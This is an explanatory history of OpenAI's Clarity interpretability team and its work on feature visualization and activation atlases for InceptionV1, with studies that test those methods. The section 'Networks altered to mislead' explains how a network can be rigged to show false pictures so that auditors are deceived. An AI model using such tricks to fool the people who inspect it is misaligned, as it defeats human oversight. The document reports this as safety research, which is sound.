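# OpenAI's Clarity team and interpretability as a separate safety bet, 2018–2020

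## The team, its dates and the networks it studied

The Clarity team, led by Chris Olah, was a small research group at OpenAI from late 2018 to the end of 2020. Its members worked on interpretability, which is research that tries to explain what a trained neural network computes by examining its insides. They mostly studied a single network that sorts photographs into categories. They regarded this as safety research. OpenAI's *Introducing activation atlases*, an announcement from the team's first months, explains that people who do not understand a network are badly placed to audit it before they rely on it. Olah left at the end of 2020 and went on to co-found Anthropic, a rival company.

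Other safety researchers at OpenAI were working on what is now called scalable oversight, which means methods that let people supervise AI systems on tasks too hard for an unaided person to judge. They started with learning from human preferences, which Daniel Ziegler, an engineer on OpenAI's safety team, explained in the interview *PhD or programming?* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018). A person watches two clips of a simulated one-legged robot and picks the better attempt at a backflip. After a few hundred such choices, the system has learned a scoring rule that a programmer would have struggled to write down. Two further proposals, debate and amplification, dealt with questions where a person cannot easily tell which answer is better. In debate, two AI systems argue against each other and a person judges. In amplification, a person splits a hard question into easier ones and answers it with a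 model's help on the parts, and the results are then used to train a stronger model. All of these methods work on a model's outputs, whereas the Clarity team studied the arithmetic that produces them.

### How an image classifier works

A computer stores a photograph as a grid of numbers. In a grey image, each number might be the brightness of one pixel, from 0 for black to 1 for white. A neural network passes these numbers through a series of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, and adds a constant. If the total is negative, the neuron outputs zero; otherwise it outputs the total. Engineers call this rule ReLU (for "rectified linear unit") and write it max(0, x). The neuron's output is called its activation.

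Take a strip of image two pixels high and five pixels wide, in which both rows read 0, 0, 1, 1, 0. It shows a bright bar on a dark ground. Neuron A has a view of two by two pixels, with a weight of −1 on each left-hand pixel, +1 on each right-hand pixel, and a constant of zero. Neuron B has the same weights with the signs reversed. Each view fits on the strip in four positions:

| Position, from left to right | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
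|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels in each row of the view | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Neuron A, total | 0 | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Neuron A, activation after ReLU | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Neuron B, total | 0 | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| Neuron B, activation after ReLU | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Neuron A responds where dark gives way to bright, and neuron B where bright gives way to dark. A second layer has one neuron, C, which takes input from three neighbouring positions in the first layer. C has a weight of +1 on A's activation at the leftmost position, +1 on B's activation at the rightmost, zero on every other input, and a constant of −3. Over positions 2 to 4 the total is 2 + 2 − 3 = 1, so C fires. Over positions 1 to 3 it is −3, so C outputs zero. If the bar continued to the right-hand edge of the strip, B would output zero and C's total would be 2 − 3 = −1, so C would also output zero. C therefore detects a bright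 bar exactly two pixels wide, and anyone who knows what A and B respond to can work this out from C's weights. The Clarity team's later work depends on the hope that people can do the same in a network whose weights no person chose.

A network that uses the same set of weights at every position is called convolutional. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) explain in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* that without this sharing, a network has to learn the same edge detector separately for each place an edge might appear. Real networks have far more neurons, each with a larger view. Two neurons in neighbouring layers may be connected by a five-by-five grid of weights, some positive, through which the earlier neuron excites the later one, and some negative, through which it inhibits the later one.

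In the example, neuron A gives four activations, one per position. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) reserved "neuron" for a detector at a single position and used "channel" for the same detector across all positions. By 2020 the team mostly used "neuron" for the whole channel, as we do here. The activations of all neurons in a layer at one position form a list of numbers, or vector. At position 2 in the example, the vector is (2, 0). In the middle layers of the network that the team studied, the vector has around 500 entries.

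Training sets the network's weights automatically. It starts from random weights, runs labelled photographs through the network in batches, and after each batch adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the errors. The last layer gives one score per label, and the label with the highest score is the network's answer. Training produces millions of weights that work, but no record of what each one does.

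### ImageNet and InceptionV1

The photographs came from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images that became the standard test for classifiers. The usual version has 1,000 labels, including "carbonara", "snorkel" and "frying pan". About a hundred are dog breeds, which is why dog snouts, dog ears and dog fur appear so often in the team's findings.

InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, is a convolutional classifier from Google that won the classification task in the 2014 ImageNet competition. Carter (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, a post on Google's research blog, describes it as having about ten layers with hundreds of neurons each. Olah, in his 2020 conference talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, put the total at about 10,000 neurons. The figures agree only loosely, presumably because each named layer has several parts and the count depends on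 which parts one includes. The layers have names such as mixed3b and mixed4c, and the team referred to a neuron by layer and number, so neuron 447 of layer mixed4c, which appears to detect cars, is 4c:447.

A handful of people can work through ten thousand neurons, which was part of the network's appeal. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues wrote in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) that they used it because its neurons seemed "unusually semantically meaningful", though they did not yet know why. The researchers therefore picked their main network partly because it looked easy to understand, which bears on how far the results carry over to other networks. The team also studied other image classifiers, including AlexNet, VGG19 and a residual network, but in much less depth. By 2020 its main network was six years old, a long time in this field.

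### Members and name

Olah came to OpenAI from Google. Google's blog post *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, published on 6 March 2018 to announce the article of the same title, lists him as a research scientist at Google Brain, then one of Google's AI research groups. By late 2018 OpenAI had hired him and Ludwig Schubert, a collaborator on the Google work. OpenAI's announcement of activation atlases, published a year after the Google post, listed the two as its authors.

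That announcement doesn't name the team. The name "Clarity" was public by November 2019, when a forum post, *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, introduced Olah as the leader of OpenAI's Clarity team. (The writer had gone back and forth with Olah but warned that the post was an interpretation of his beliefs.) The public record doesn't show when, between those two dates, OpenAI made the group a team, so "late 2018" is only the date when Olah and Schubert arrived.

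The best evidence for the team's membership is two documents from 2020, which differ on one person. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), the essay that opened the team's series on circuits, has six authors: Olah, Nick Cammarata, Schubert, Gabriel Goh, Michael Petrov and Shan Carter. It lists all six at OpenAI and thanks "the entire Clarity team". In his conference talk a few months later, Olah named Schubert, Cammarata, Goh and Petrov as the team and put Carter among friends "at other orgs". Carter had been at Google in March 2019. He may have moved to OpenAI and left before the talk, or one of the lists may be imprecise. Either way, the team had five or six people in the first half of 2020.

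According to the essay, Olah first tried to explain neurons through their weights in 2018 and built tools for the purpose. Goh extended the work and described how several neurons operate. Cammarata then studied larger circuits (sets of features and the weights that connect them) and the neurons that detect curves. Schubert analysed a family of neurons that respond to a change from coarse to fine texture. Petrov and Carter built the underlying software with Cammarata and Schubert. Olah changed employers in 2018, so it is unclear from the essay whether the study of weights began at Google or at OpenAI.

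*Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, published on 8 December 2020, adds Chelsea Voss of OpenAI to the author list and leaves Schubert's affiliation blank, which may mean that he had already left. Author lists don't reliably show who worked at OpenAI, because outsiders could join the circuits project through a public chat channel. In 2020 Olah counted more than 300 members in the channel, of whom about 20 were active and about 10 were researchers with their own circuits projects.

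### Which work was whose

The two earliest of Olah's well-known articles on image networks appeared before he moved to OpenAI, but accounts of the Clarity team often credit it with everything he published on the subject from 2017 on. The mistake is easy to make because the same few people wrote about the same network before and after the move, and published in *Distill*, an online journal Olah had founded.

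*Feature Visualization*, published on 7 November 2017, describes how to use optimization to make an image that strongly activates a chosen neuron. In March 2018, Google presented it as its own work, part of a line of research going back to DeepDream, the company's psychedelic image software of 2015. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, which combines such images with estimates of each neuron's influence on the final label, is also Google work. Its seven authors thank Google Brain for its support and trace many of the ideas to Alexander Mordvintsev, who built the first demonstrations in 2015. Lucid, the software library used to make the images, also came out under Google's name. The OpenAI team continued to use it and helped maintain it.

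The activation atlas, a map of the combinations of neurons that fire together, was a joint project of OpenAI and Google. Judging by the contributions described in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (Carter, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019), Google did the larger part. Carter, at Google, wrote most of the article and ran most of the experiments, and Ian Johnson, also at Google, provided the original inspiration. Schubert tested the atlas's predictions numerically, and Olah contributed technical work and a good deal of the writing.

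The team's own work starts in March 2020 with *Zoom In*. In April, OpenAI released *Microscope*, a website with pictures of every significant neuron in a set of image networks. InfoQ (2020), a software news site, counted eight networks in its coverage that month, though OpenAI's own page gives eight in one place and nine in another. The same six people produced *Zoom In* and *Microscope*, and later that year they published *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020), the first detailed study of a neuron family.

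Five more circuits articles are dated 2021, after Olah had left, and he is an author of all five. *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, by Schubert, Voss and colleagues, describes the neurons for changes of texture that Schubert had analysed by March 2020. *Curve Circuits*, by Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, explains how the network builds its curve detectors. *Visualizing Weights*, by Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, describes ways to display weights. *Branch Specialization*, by Voss, Goh and colleagues, and *Weight Banding*, by Petrov, Voss and colleagues, deal with larger patterns in a network's structure.

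| Date | Work or event | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|
| 7 November 2017 | *Feature Visualization* | Google |
| 6 March 2018 | *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* | Google |
| Late 2018 | Olah and Schubert join OpenAI | |
| 6 March 2019 | *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* | Google and OpenAI jointly |
| November 2019 | Name "Clarity" in public use | OpenAI |
| 10 March 2020 | *Zoom In* | Clarity team |
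| April 2020 | *Microscope* | Clarity team |
| 2020 | *Curve Detectors* | Clarity team |
| 8 December 2020 | *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* | Clarity team and Voss |
| 27 January 2021 | *High-Low Frequency Detectors* | Circuits project, after Olah's departure |
| 30 January 2021 | *Curve Circuits* | Circuits project, after Olah's departure |
| 4 February 2021 | *Visualizing Weights* | Circuits project, after Olah's departure |
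| 2021 | *Branch Specialization*, *Weight Banding* | Circuits project, after Olah's departure |

At least part of the work published in 2021, after Olah's departure, was done earlier. *Curve Circuits* centres on a set of curve detectors whose weights the researchers set by hand, and *Zoom In* had already offered such a reconstruction as evidence in March 2020. Cammarata and colleagues also write that much of the research on curve neurons came before they decided to split it into separate papers. Counting publications by year would therefore overstate the group's activity in 2021 and understate it in 2019.

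For the two Google articles and the atlas, *Distill* brought in an acting editor who was not one of the authors and published three reviews of each. The circuits series, which is the work most clearly the Clarity team's own, had looser rules and the lightest outside checking before publication. Earlier authors in the series decided what to include, and the journal asked readers to treat its contents as early, exploratory research.

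## Pictures of what a neuron responds to

Neuron A in the example above was easy to understand because its four weights were visible and its inputs were pixels. A neuron in the middle of InceptionV1 takes its inputs from hundreds of other neurons, so its weights are hard to interpret without knowing what those neurons respond to. The Clarity team usually started with feature visualization, the picture-making method that Olah had worked on at Google.

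### Climbing towards a higher activation

Write f(x) for the activation that an image x produces in the chosen neuron. The aim is to find the image with the highest activation:

x* = arg max f(x)

Nobody can try every possible image, so the software starts from random noise and improves it in small steps. At each step it computes the gradient, which gives for every pixel the change in activation that a slight brightening would cause, and moves all the pixels accordingly:

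x ← x + η · ∂f/∂x

Here η is the step size. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) notes that this resembles training, except that the image changes while the weights stay fixed. The process ends at a local maximum, which may not be the highest one.

For neuron A, the gradient is its weights, −1 for each left-hand pixel and +1 for each right-hand pixel. Suppose the two rows of its view start at 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4, 0.7. The total is 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4. One step of size 0.1 darkens the left-hand pixels and brightens the right-hand ones, so the rows become 0.4, 0.7 and 0.3, 0.8, and the total rises to 0.8. After five steps, with brightness capped at 0 and 1, both rows are 0, 1 and the total is 2. The noise has turned into a dark-to-bright edge, which is what neuron A detects. In a deep network the gradient depends on the current image, so the software has to recompute it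 at every step.

The function f can be the activation of one neuron at one position or of a whole channel across all positions. *Feature Visualization* used whole channels for most of its images. To picture a label such as "snorkel", it maximized the label's raw score rather than its probability, because the easiest way to raise a probability is often to make the other labels less likely.

Dumitru Erhan and colleagues introduced this kind of image optimization in 2009. The 2017 article built on DeepDream, a piece of Google software. Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) presented the DeepDream technique in *Inceptionism*, published on Google's research blog on 18 June, when Olah was an intern at Google. They released the code two weeks later in a second post, *DeepDream* (2015). DeepDream maximizes the sum of the squares of a whole layer's activations. Since the slope of a² is 2a, the neurons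 that already fire most get the strongest push, and whatever the layer faintly detects in a photograph grows with every step. The resulting pictures are striking, but they don't isolate what any single neuron responds to.

### Noise, and four remedies

On a real network, the plain method produces an image full of fine static that means nothing to a person, although the neuron responds to it strongly. Tuning the step size doesn't help. Researchers call such patterns high-frequency because they change from one pixel to the next. They seem closely related to adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly and deliberately to make a network misclassify them.

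*Feature Visualization* traces part of the problem to layers that skip positions. Suppose a layer covers a window three pixels wide and moves it two pixels at a time. Every second pixel then falls inside two windows, and the pixels between fall inside only one. When the software works backwards from the neuron to the image, pixels in two windows receive gradient from two places and the others from one, which produces a checkerboard pattern in the image. The paper does not consider this the full explanation.

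Optimizing an image to activate a neuron produces static unless researchers restrict the search in some way. At the other extreme, they give up optimization and look through the dataset for photographs that activate the neuron. Most methods fall between an unrestricted search and using only existing photographs.

A frequency penalty discourages differences between neighbouring pixels. The software maximizes f(x) − λ · (total variation of x), where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Blurring the image after each step has a similar effect. Real edges are also sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, so the penalty discourages them along with the noise. A blur that preserves edges helps a little.

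Another method, random jitter and rotation, slightly shifts, turns or rescales the image before each step. Moving the image by one pixel stops the neuron from responding to static that depends on exact alignment with the network's grid, but has little effect on its response to a recognizable shape such as an ear. Even small movements are therefore very effective at removing static.

A learned prior is a second model, trained on photographs, that confines the search to realistic images. One version is a generator that turns a list of numbers into a picture, and the software searches over those numbers. This gives the most lifelike results, but if the picture shows an ear, nobody can be sure whether the ear came from the network under study or the generator.

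The fourth remedy, and the main technical contribution of the 2017 article, changes the coordinates used for gradient ascent. Any image is a sum of waves, some broad and some fine, and a Fourier transform gives the strength of each. In photographs the broad waves are much stronger. The method stores the image as a list of numbers z, one for each wave, and sets the strength of wave k to s_k · z_k, where s_k is larger for broad waves, so that all the numbers in z have the same typical size. A plain gradient step then changes the strength of wave k by η · s_k² · (slope of f along that wave), because the factor s_k enters once in computing the slope and again in converting z_k back to a wave strength. A wave ten times weaker in photographs therefore changes a hundred times more slowly. The article used Adam, a variant of gradient ascent that evens out the steps in z, so the ratio is closer to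 ten. The method also replaces the red, green and blue values with less correlated colour coordinates, because in photographs the three values tend to rise and fall together.

This change leaves every peak where it was and affects only which peak the climb reaches and how fast. It was hard to tell whether the change only speeds up the search or also restricts it. Longer runs kept improving the images, which suggests that it only speeds up the search. But with every other remedy switched off, the new coordinates still seemed to reduce the static.

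### One neuron, from noise to picture

The article's standard recipe for picturing neuron 143 of layer mixed4a, for example, starts with random noise stored in the new coordinates. In each of 2,560 steps, the software pads the image, shifts it by up to 16 pixels, scales it by up to 5%, rotates it by up to 5 degrees, shifts it again by up to 8 pixels and crops the padding. It then runs the network as far as mixed4a, reads the activation of channel 143 and uses the gradient to adjust the stored numbers. The finished picture contains eyes and downward-curving edges, and a viewer might well conclude that the neuron detects the tops of dogs' heads.

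That conclusion is wrong, or at least too narrow. To find out what else might activate a neuron, the authors optimized several pictures at once and rewarded them for being different. For each picture they computed a table G, known as a Gram matrix, whose entry for channels i and j is

G_ij = Σ (activation of i) × (activation of j), summed over all positions

The table records which channels fire together but not where, so it describes something like the picture's texture. The diversity term is

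C = − Σ (cosine similarity of G_a and G_b), summed over all pairs of different pictures a and b

Cosine similarity is 1 when two tables have the same proportions and 0 when they have nothing in common. Maximizing C together with the activation makes the pictures differ from one another while each still has to activate the neuron.

For neuron 143, some of the new pictures had no eyes, and one had edges that curved upwards, but all of them showed fur. Photographs from the dataset broadly confirmed that the neuron responds to fur. One showed a spoon whose colour and texture were close enough to dog fur to activate it. The same method produced several kinds of ball for a neuron in layer mixed5a. For neuron 4e:55, it produced cats, foxes and cars, so that neuron is polysemantic, meaning it responds to several unrelated things. Because the diversity term pushes the pictures to differ, it can add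 irrelevant details, such as stray eyes, or separate the pictures in unnatural ways.

### What the team claimed for the pictures

*Feature Visualization* (2017) gave a reason for preferring optimized images to photographs. A photograph that activates a neuron also contains whatever usually accompanies the cause, such as the rest of the dog when the neuron responds to fur, whereas the software added everything in an optimized image to raise the activation. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues made the stronger claim that such a picture "establishes a causal link". They did not treat it as sufficient, and also used dataset photographs to test how the neuron behaves in practice and whether something else activates it. For the curve detectors, the picture was only the first of seven arguments. *Feature Visualization* had already warned that feature visualization alone would "never give a completely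 satisfactory understanding".

The team made a fairly modest claim about what the pictures prove and a stronger one about what they add to photographs. Outsiders could test the stronger claim in experiments with people.

### Two tests on people

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) ran the first such test at the University of Tübingen while the Clarity team was still at OpenAI, and reported it in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. They used InceptionV1 and the 2017 method. In the main version, a participant saw nine images that strongly activated a channel and nine that activated it least, either all synthetic or all photographs. The participant then chose which of two new photographs also activated the channel strongly, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

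In the first experiment, ten people familiar with such networks judged 45 channels. They chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic images and 92% with photographs, and answered about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. Without any reference images, they were close to chance. A second experiment, with 23 people and 80 channels, found no significant difference between experts and lay people. Whether the channels were sampled at random or chosen for looking interpretable also made little difference, which addresses the suspicion that published pictures are chosen to flatter the method.

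The pictures clearly helped participants, but photographs helped more. This may be partly because photographs are easier to match to other photographs than synthetic images are. Borowski and colleagues replied, fairly, that the purpose of an explanation is to predict what a network does with natural images. The design has another weakness that bears directly on the team's claim: it cannot measure whether a picture helps people separate what a channel responds to from things that accompany it. Suppose a channel detects dogs' ears, but a participant decides that it detects grass because the dogs in the photographs stand on grass. The correct new photograph probably shows a dog on grass too, so the participant would still choose it.

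*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) also criticises the format. It replaced the strongly activating images in a later version of the test with ones from the middle of the range, which should have told participants almost nothing. Participants still scored 60.0% on one network and 53.6% on another, apparently by ruling out the photograph that resembled the weakly activating images. The scores from 2020 may therefore overstate how well people understood the channels. Elimination doesn't fully explain the advantage of photographs, however. They still led by 73% to about 65% in a condition of the second experiment where participants saw a single strongly activating image and no weakly activating ones.

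In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues designed a second test to examine the causal claim. They took a photograph that strongly activated a channel of InceptionV1 and made two copies, each with a different part hidden by a grey or coloured square of 90 by 90 pixels. In one copy, the square was placed where it lowered the activation most, and in the other, where it lowered the activation least. Participants had to pick the copy that still activated the channel more. Someone who thinks an ear detector responds to grass should fail this test, because the two copies differ only in which part is hidden.

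The study recruited 323 people online and analysed fifty in each of five groups. Four groups saw nine reference images, and the fifth saw none:

| Test | Synthetic images | Photographs | No images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borowski and colleagues, first experiment | 82% | 92% | close to 50% |
| Borowski and colleagues, second experiment, nine images of each kind | 72% | 91% | not tested |
| Zimmermann and colleagues, hidden squares | 67% | 66–67% | 60% |

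Participants scored about seven percentage points higher with synthetic images than with no images, but not significantly higher than with photographs. Photographs blurred everywhere except the most important patch worked equally well, as did a mixture of five photographs and four synthetic images, the closest the study came to the team's own advice to use both. Two of the authors took the test themselves and scored only one to six points higher, so careless participants do not explain the result. Simply choosing the copy whose square hides the least of the main object, without using any reference images, scored 63%.

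These results are evidence against the idea that optimized images help people understand causes better than photographs do, at least for this kind of question. They are weaker evidence about how useful the pictures are to a researcher. A square of fixed size often covers more or less than the part that matters, and accuracy rose when the two copies differed more in activation, so some of the difficulty came from the task itself. Participants also could not follow up a guess, whereas the team used its pictures to form guesses and then checked them in other ways. The thesis *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports a repeat of the hidden-square test with 174 people and units from the output layer, in which the type of visualization significantly affected how often people chose correctly. Those units are an easier case because each one stands for a label that people know.

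### Networks altered to mislead

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, asked whether the pictures could be wrong altogether. They built a small circuit that gives a neuron one behaviour on photographs and another during feature visualization. Suppose F is a unit that responds to feathers and D one that responds to doughnuts. The researchers trained a detector E that outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthetic image, which is easy because the two look so different at every stage of the optimization. With a very large constant k, they connected three more units:

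B = max(0, D − k · E)

C = max(0, F − k · (1 − E))

A = B + C

On a photograph, E is 1, the large constant drives B to zero, and A behaves exactly like F. On a synthetic image, E is 0, C outputs zero, and A behaves like D. A picture made of A would therefore show a doughnut, although A responds to feathers in photographs. The researchers did this to the whole last layer of InceptionV1, and in one version they made its pictures show the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

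A second method did not need a detector. Synthetic images usually activate a channel about ten times as strongly as even the best photographs, as Borowski and colleagues had also noticed. Geirhos and colleagues used this difference by adding units that stay inactive at any activation a photograph produces and take over above that level. All 512 units in one layer of another network, ResNet-50, then produced nearly the same picture, and the network's accuracy did not change.

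Both tricks require someone who can alter the network and wants to deceive, which the authors agree may rarely be realistic. They still matter for safety because OpenAI had presented interpretability as a way to audit networks, and a dishonest developer could use them to fool an auditor who relied on pictures. An auditor who also traced A's connections would probably find E and its enormous weights, so this trick is less of a threat to the close study of weights that the Clarity team took up later.

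The researchers tested whether ordinary networks have a similar problem. They made pictures for the labels of an unaltered InceptionV1 and compared the activations from these pictures, layer by layer, with the activations from photographs. They scaled the similarity scores so that two photographs with the same label scored 1 and two with different labels scored 0. Through the first two thirds of the network, the picture for a label was about as similar to photographs of other things as to photographs with that label. The similarity rose only in the last third. They concluded that feature visualization "does not explain how neural networks process natural images".

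This is the most serious result against the team's causal claim, because it involves no tampering. The software put everything in the picture there to make the neuron fire, so the picture shows one way to make it fire, but a photograph may make it fire in a different way. Still, the check covered only the last layer, where the correct answer is known in advance, while the Clarity team mostly studied neurons in earlier layers. It is also unclear how similar a good picture should be to a photograph, since an image of repeated dog parts with no background will differ from a photograph in many ways that have little to do with dogs. The paper allows for differences in simple features but argues that the layers that detect parts of objects should respond similarly to both.

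### What a maximum can guarantee

The last part of *Don't trust your eyes* examines mathematically how well perfect feature visualization could predict a unit's activation for any other image. Perfect feature visualization would give the images with the highest and lowest activations, along with both values. Guessing halfway between the two values is never off by more than half the range, and the paper proves that no method can guarantee a smaller error for neural networks in general. For every unit and method of prediction, there is another unit with the same two images and values for which the method is off by at least half the range on some image. Nor can anyone be sure from this information whether a new image's activation is nearer the top or the bottom of the range.

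Two neurons can have identical pictures and still respond differently to photographs. Both might reach their maximum of 1 on the same synthetic dog and their minimum of 0 on the same grey square, while one gives 0.9 for almost every photograph of a dog and the other gives 0.1. Guaranteeing a correct prediction from the pictures requires strong prior knowledge of the neuron. If the input were a single number and the activation a straight line, the two extremes would determine every value between them, but with even two inputs, knowing that the activation is linear is no longer enough.

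The theorem shows that a picture can't prove how a neuron responds to other inputs. It doesn't show that the pictures usually mislead, because it doesn't establish how often training produces neurons like the second one. A finite collection of photographs couldn't give a guarantee either if nothing else were known about the function. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualization to explore rather than to confirm, and always together with other methods such as dataset photographs, for which they cite Olah's own articles. They note that an adversary can also manipulate the evidence from dataset photographs.

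### Later versions of the method

The 2017 recipe works poorly on newer image networks. Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, used it to make pictures of ImageNet labels and then ran the pictures through the same networks. ResNet-50 assigned only 21% of them to the intended label, and a large vision transformer, a newer kind of network, 17%. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) proposed fixing the strength of every wave at a natural level and optimizing only their positions. This raised the figures to 29% and 25% on the same two networks.

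*VITAL* adjusts the image until the activations in several layers have the same distribution as those from real photographs, rather than maximizing activation. The share of correct labels rises to 99.9% and 90%, and the 58 people in its user study also understood these pictures better. This approach somewhat weakens the original argument for synthetic images, since a picture modelled on photographs can include things that merely appear alongside what the neuron responds to. Görgün and colleagues try to prevent this by giving more weight to activations that matter to the chosen neuron. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) warns that any hand-designed restriction may introduce biases from outside the network, and proposes a method to avoid them.

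Hoping to avoid neurons like 4e:55, many researchers now make pictures of the features found by a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to split a layer's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* (2026) applies optimization in Fourier coordinates to such features in a medical network. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) does something similar for a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise in stages. At two of the three stages where one feature was most active, both the pictures and the matching images from the dataset showed a human figure. At the third stage, the pictures were blank.

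Synthetic images are still very different from ordinary inputs. In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026), a study of a model of human brain activity, an optimized image activated the model's face area about four times as strongly as a photograph of a face. Researchers now account for this difference. For example, Colin and colleagues showed their participants a synthetic image of each feature alongside nine photographs, with heatmaps marking where the feature was active in each photograph.

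## Maps and catalogues of a whole network

A picture of one neuron leaves out the other neurons that fire with it, and InceptionV1 rarely relies on a single neuron. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* compares neurons to the 26 letters of English: someone who knows only the letters knows little about what the language can express. Researchers could already picture the combination of neurons that one photograph activates, but one photograph covers only a tiny part of what a network can recognize. Olah and his collaborators therefore made maps of a million activation vectors. The Clarity team later put pictures of every neuron in several networks online.

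### One photograph, position by position

Google's *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* starts from the activations that one photograph produces in one layer. They form a three-dimensional block of numbers, with two dimensions for position in the image and one for the channel. Slicing the block at one position gives an activation vector, and slicing it at one channel gives a heatmap of where that channel fired.

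To make a vector readable, the article replaces each channel's number with the channel's synthetic picture and sorts the pictures by activation. For a photograph of a Labrador retriever, the list might start with pictures of a floppy ear, a dog's snout and fur. The article calls this a semantic dictionary. It uses pictures rather than words because the network has several floppy-ear detectors, which seem to differ in how droopy and long the ear is and what surrounds it.

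The software can also make one picture for the whole vector by optimizing an image until it activates the same combination of neurons. Repeating this at every position gives a grid of pictures that matches the layout of the photograph, with larger pictures where the activations are stronger. In early layers the grid shows mostly edges, and in later layers it shows shapes and parts of objects.

The grid shows what the network detected, but not whether the detection affected the answer. For that, the article uses attribution, an estimate of how much each activation contributed to a label's score:

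attribution = activation × slope of the label's score with respect to that activation

A position's contribution is the sum of the attributions of all channels at that position, and a channel's contribution is the sum of its attributions over all positions. A user can then see, for example, that the floppy-ear detector supported the label "Labrador retriever" and where in the photograph it fired.

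This estimate assumes that the score changes linearly with the neuron's output. In the toy network described earlier, neuron C outputs 1 when A and B each supply 2. The slope of C's output with respect to A is 1, so A's attribution is 2 × 1 = 2. But removing A lowers C's output only from 1 to 0, because ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The researchers thought attribution was well founded between neighbouring layers, where the relationship is close to linear, but were less sure about layers further apart. They also acknowledged research suggesting that many attribution methods were unreliable.

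One photograph produces tens of thousands of activations in a layer, too many to inspect. The article uses non-negative matrix factorization to approximate them as a sum of a few groups. Each group consists of channels that tend to activate together and the positions where they do. The groups describe only that photograph, so each new photograph requires a new factorization.

### Building an activation atlas

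The activation atlas of March 2019 applies the same ideas to a million photographs. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* builds one for a single layer in five steps:

1. Run one million random ImageNet training photographs through the network as far as the chosen layer. From each photograph, keep the activation vector at one random position away from the edges.
2. Give each vector a place on a flat map. The usual tool is UMAP, an algorithm that tries to keep vectors close together on the map if they were close together in the original space.
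3. Draw a grid over the map and average all the vectors that fall in each cell.
4. Synthesize an image for each average. Optionally, draw it larger where the cell contains more vectors.
5. For each of the original vectors, estimate its contribution to all 1,000 label scores, using the attribution formula above. Average these estimates within each cell, and label the cell with whatever it supports most.

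The fourth step needs a slightly different target from the one for a single neuron. If h is the vector that the synthetic image produces and v is the cell's average, the usual method maximizes their dot product, h · v. An image can score well on this by strongly activating a few of the right neurons in the wrong proportions. Suppose v is (1, 1), so that two neurons should fire equally. An image that produces (3, 0) scores 3, which beats the 2.8 of an image that produces (1.4, 1.4), although only the second has the right mixture. The atlas instead maximizes

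(h · v) × (cosine similarity of h and v)ⁿ

With n = 1, the two scores become about 2.1 and 2.8, and the right mixture wins.

The labels are less reliable in earlier layers. In mixed5b, just before the output, label scores depend linearly on activations, so the contributions are straightforward to compute. In earlier layers the contributions are approximations, and in the earliest they are so small that the top label is fairly arbitrary, because it is hard to identify an object from a simple texture without its surroundings.

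### What the maps showed

The map of mixed4c, a middle layer, has animal heads in the top left corner. Fur and the backs of four-legged animals appear below them, followed by legs and feet on various surfaces, then bare ground, beaches and water. Other regions show text and people, and the fruit is arranged mostly by colour.

Cells that show only water have labels such as "starfish" and "hippopotamus", because water is evidence for animals that live in or near it. ImageNet has very few labels for people, so the cells that show people support "hammer", "flute" or "bow tie". The authors suspected that the fairly uniform skin colour of the people in these pictures came from the training photographs.

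Maps of different layers show how the network combines simpler detections. In mixed4c, sand and water occupy separate regions, and both support the label "sandbar". By mixed5b, a single region contains both. In mixed4d, "fireboat" draws support from separate regions for windows, cranes and water. The window region supports "streetcar" even more strongly, so the network has to tell the two vehicles apart by other features, such as water or a building in the background. The authors said they had cherry-picked this example to keep the article short.

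### Pasting in noodles and baseballs

To study how the network chooses between two labels, the authors made smaller maps from only those vectors that contributed to either one. They placed each vector horizontally by the difference between its contributions to the two labels, so that evidence for one collected on the left and evidence for the other on the right. Three of these maps had something unexpected on one side:

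| Label of the photograph | Competing label | Unexpected evidence for the competing label | What the authors pasted in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frying pan | Wok | Noodles | Noodles |
| Grey whale | Great white shark | A pattern like the stitching on a baseball | A baseball |
| Snorkel | Scuba diver | A round, shiny metal object, which also supports "steam locomotive" | An object resembling it |

The noodle result probably comes from the training data. The authors suspected that ImageNet has more photographs of noodles in woks than in frying pans, and that the network had therefore learned to treat noodles as a sign of a wok. The other two cases seem to come from detectors that serve two purposes. One responds both to red stitching on a white ball and to a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. Another, which helps the network recognize steam locomotives, apparently also helps it recognize a diver's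 air tank.

In the whale example, pasting a small baseball into the photograph changed the network's answer to "great white shark", and a larger one changed it to "baseball".

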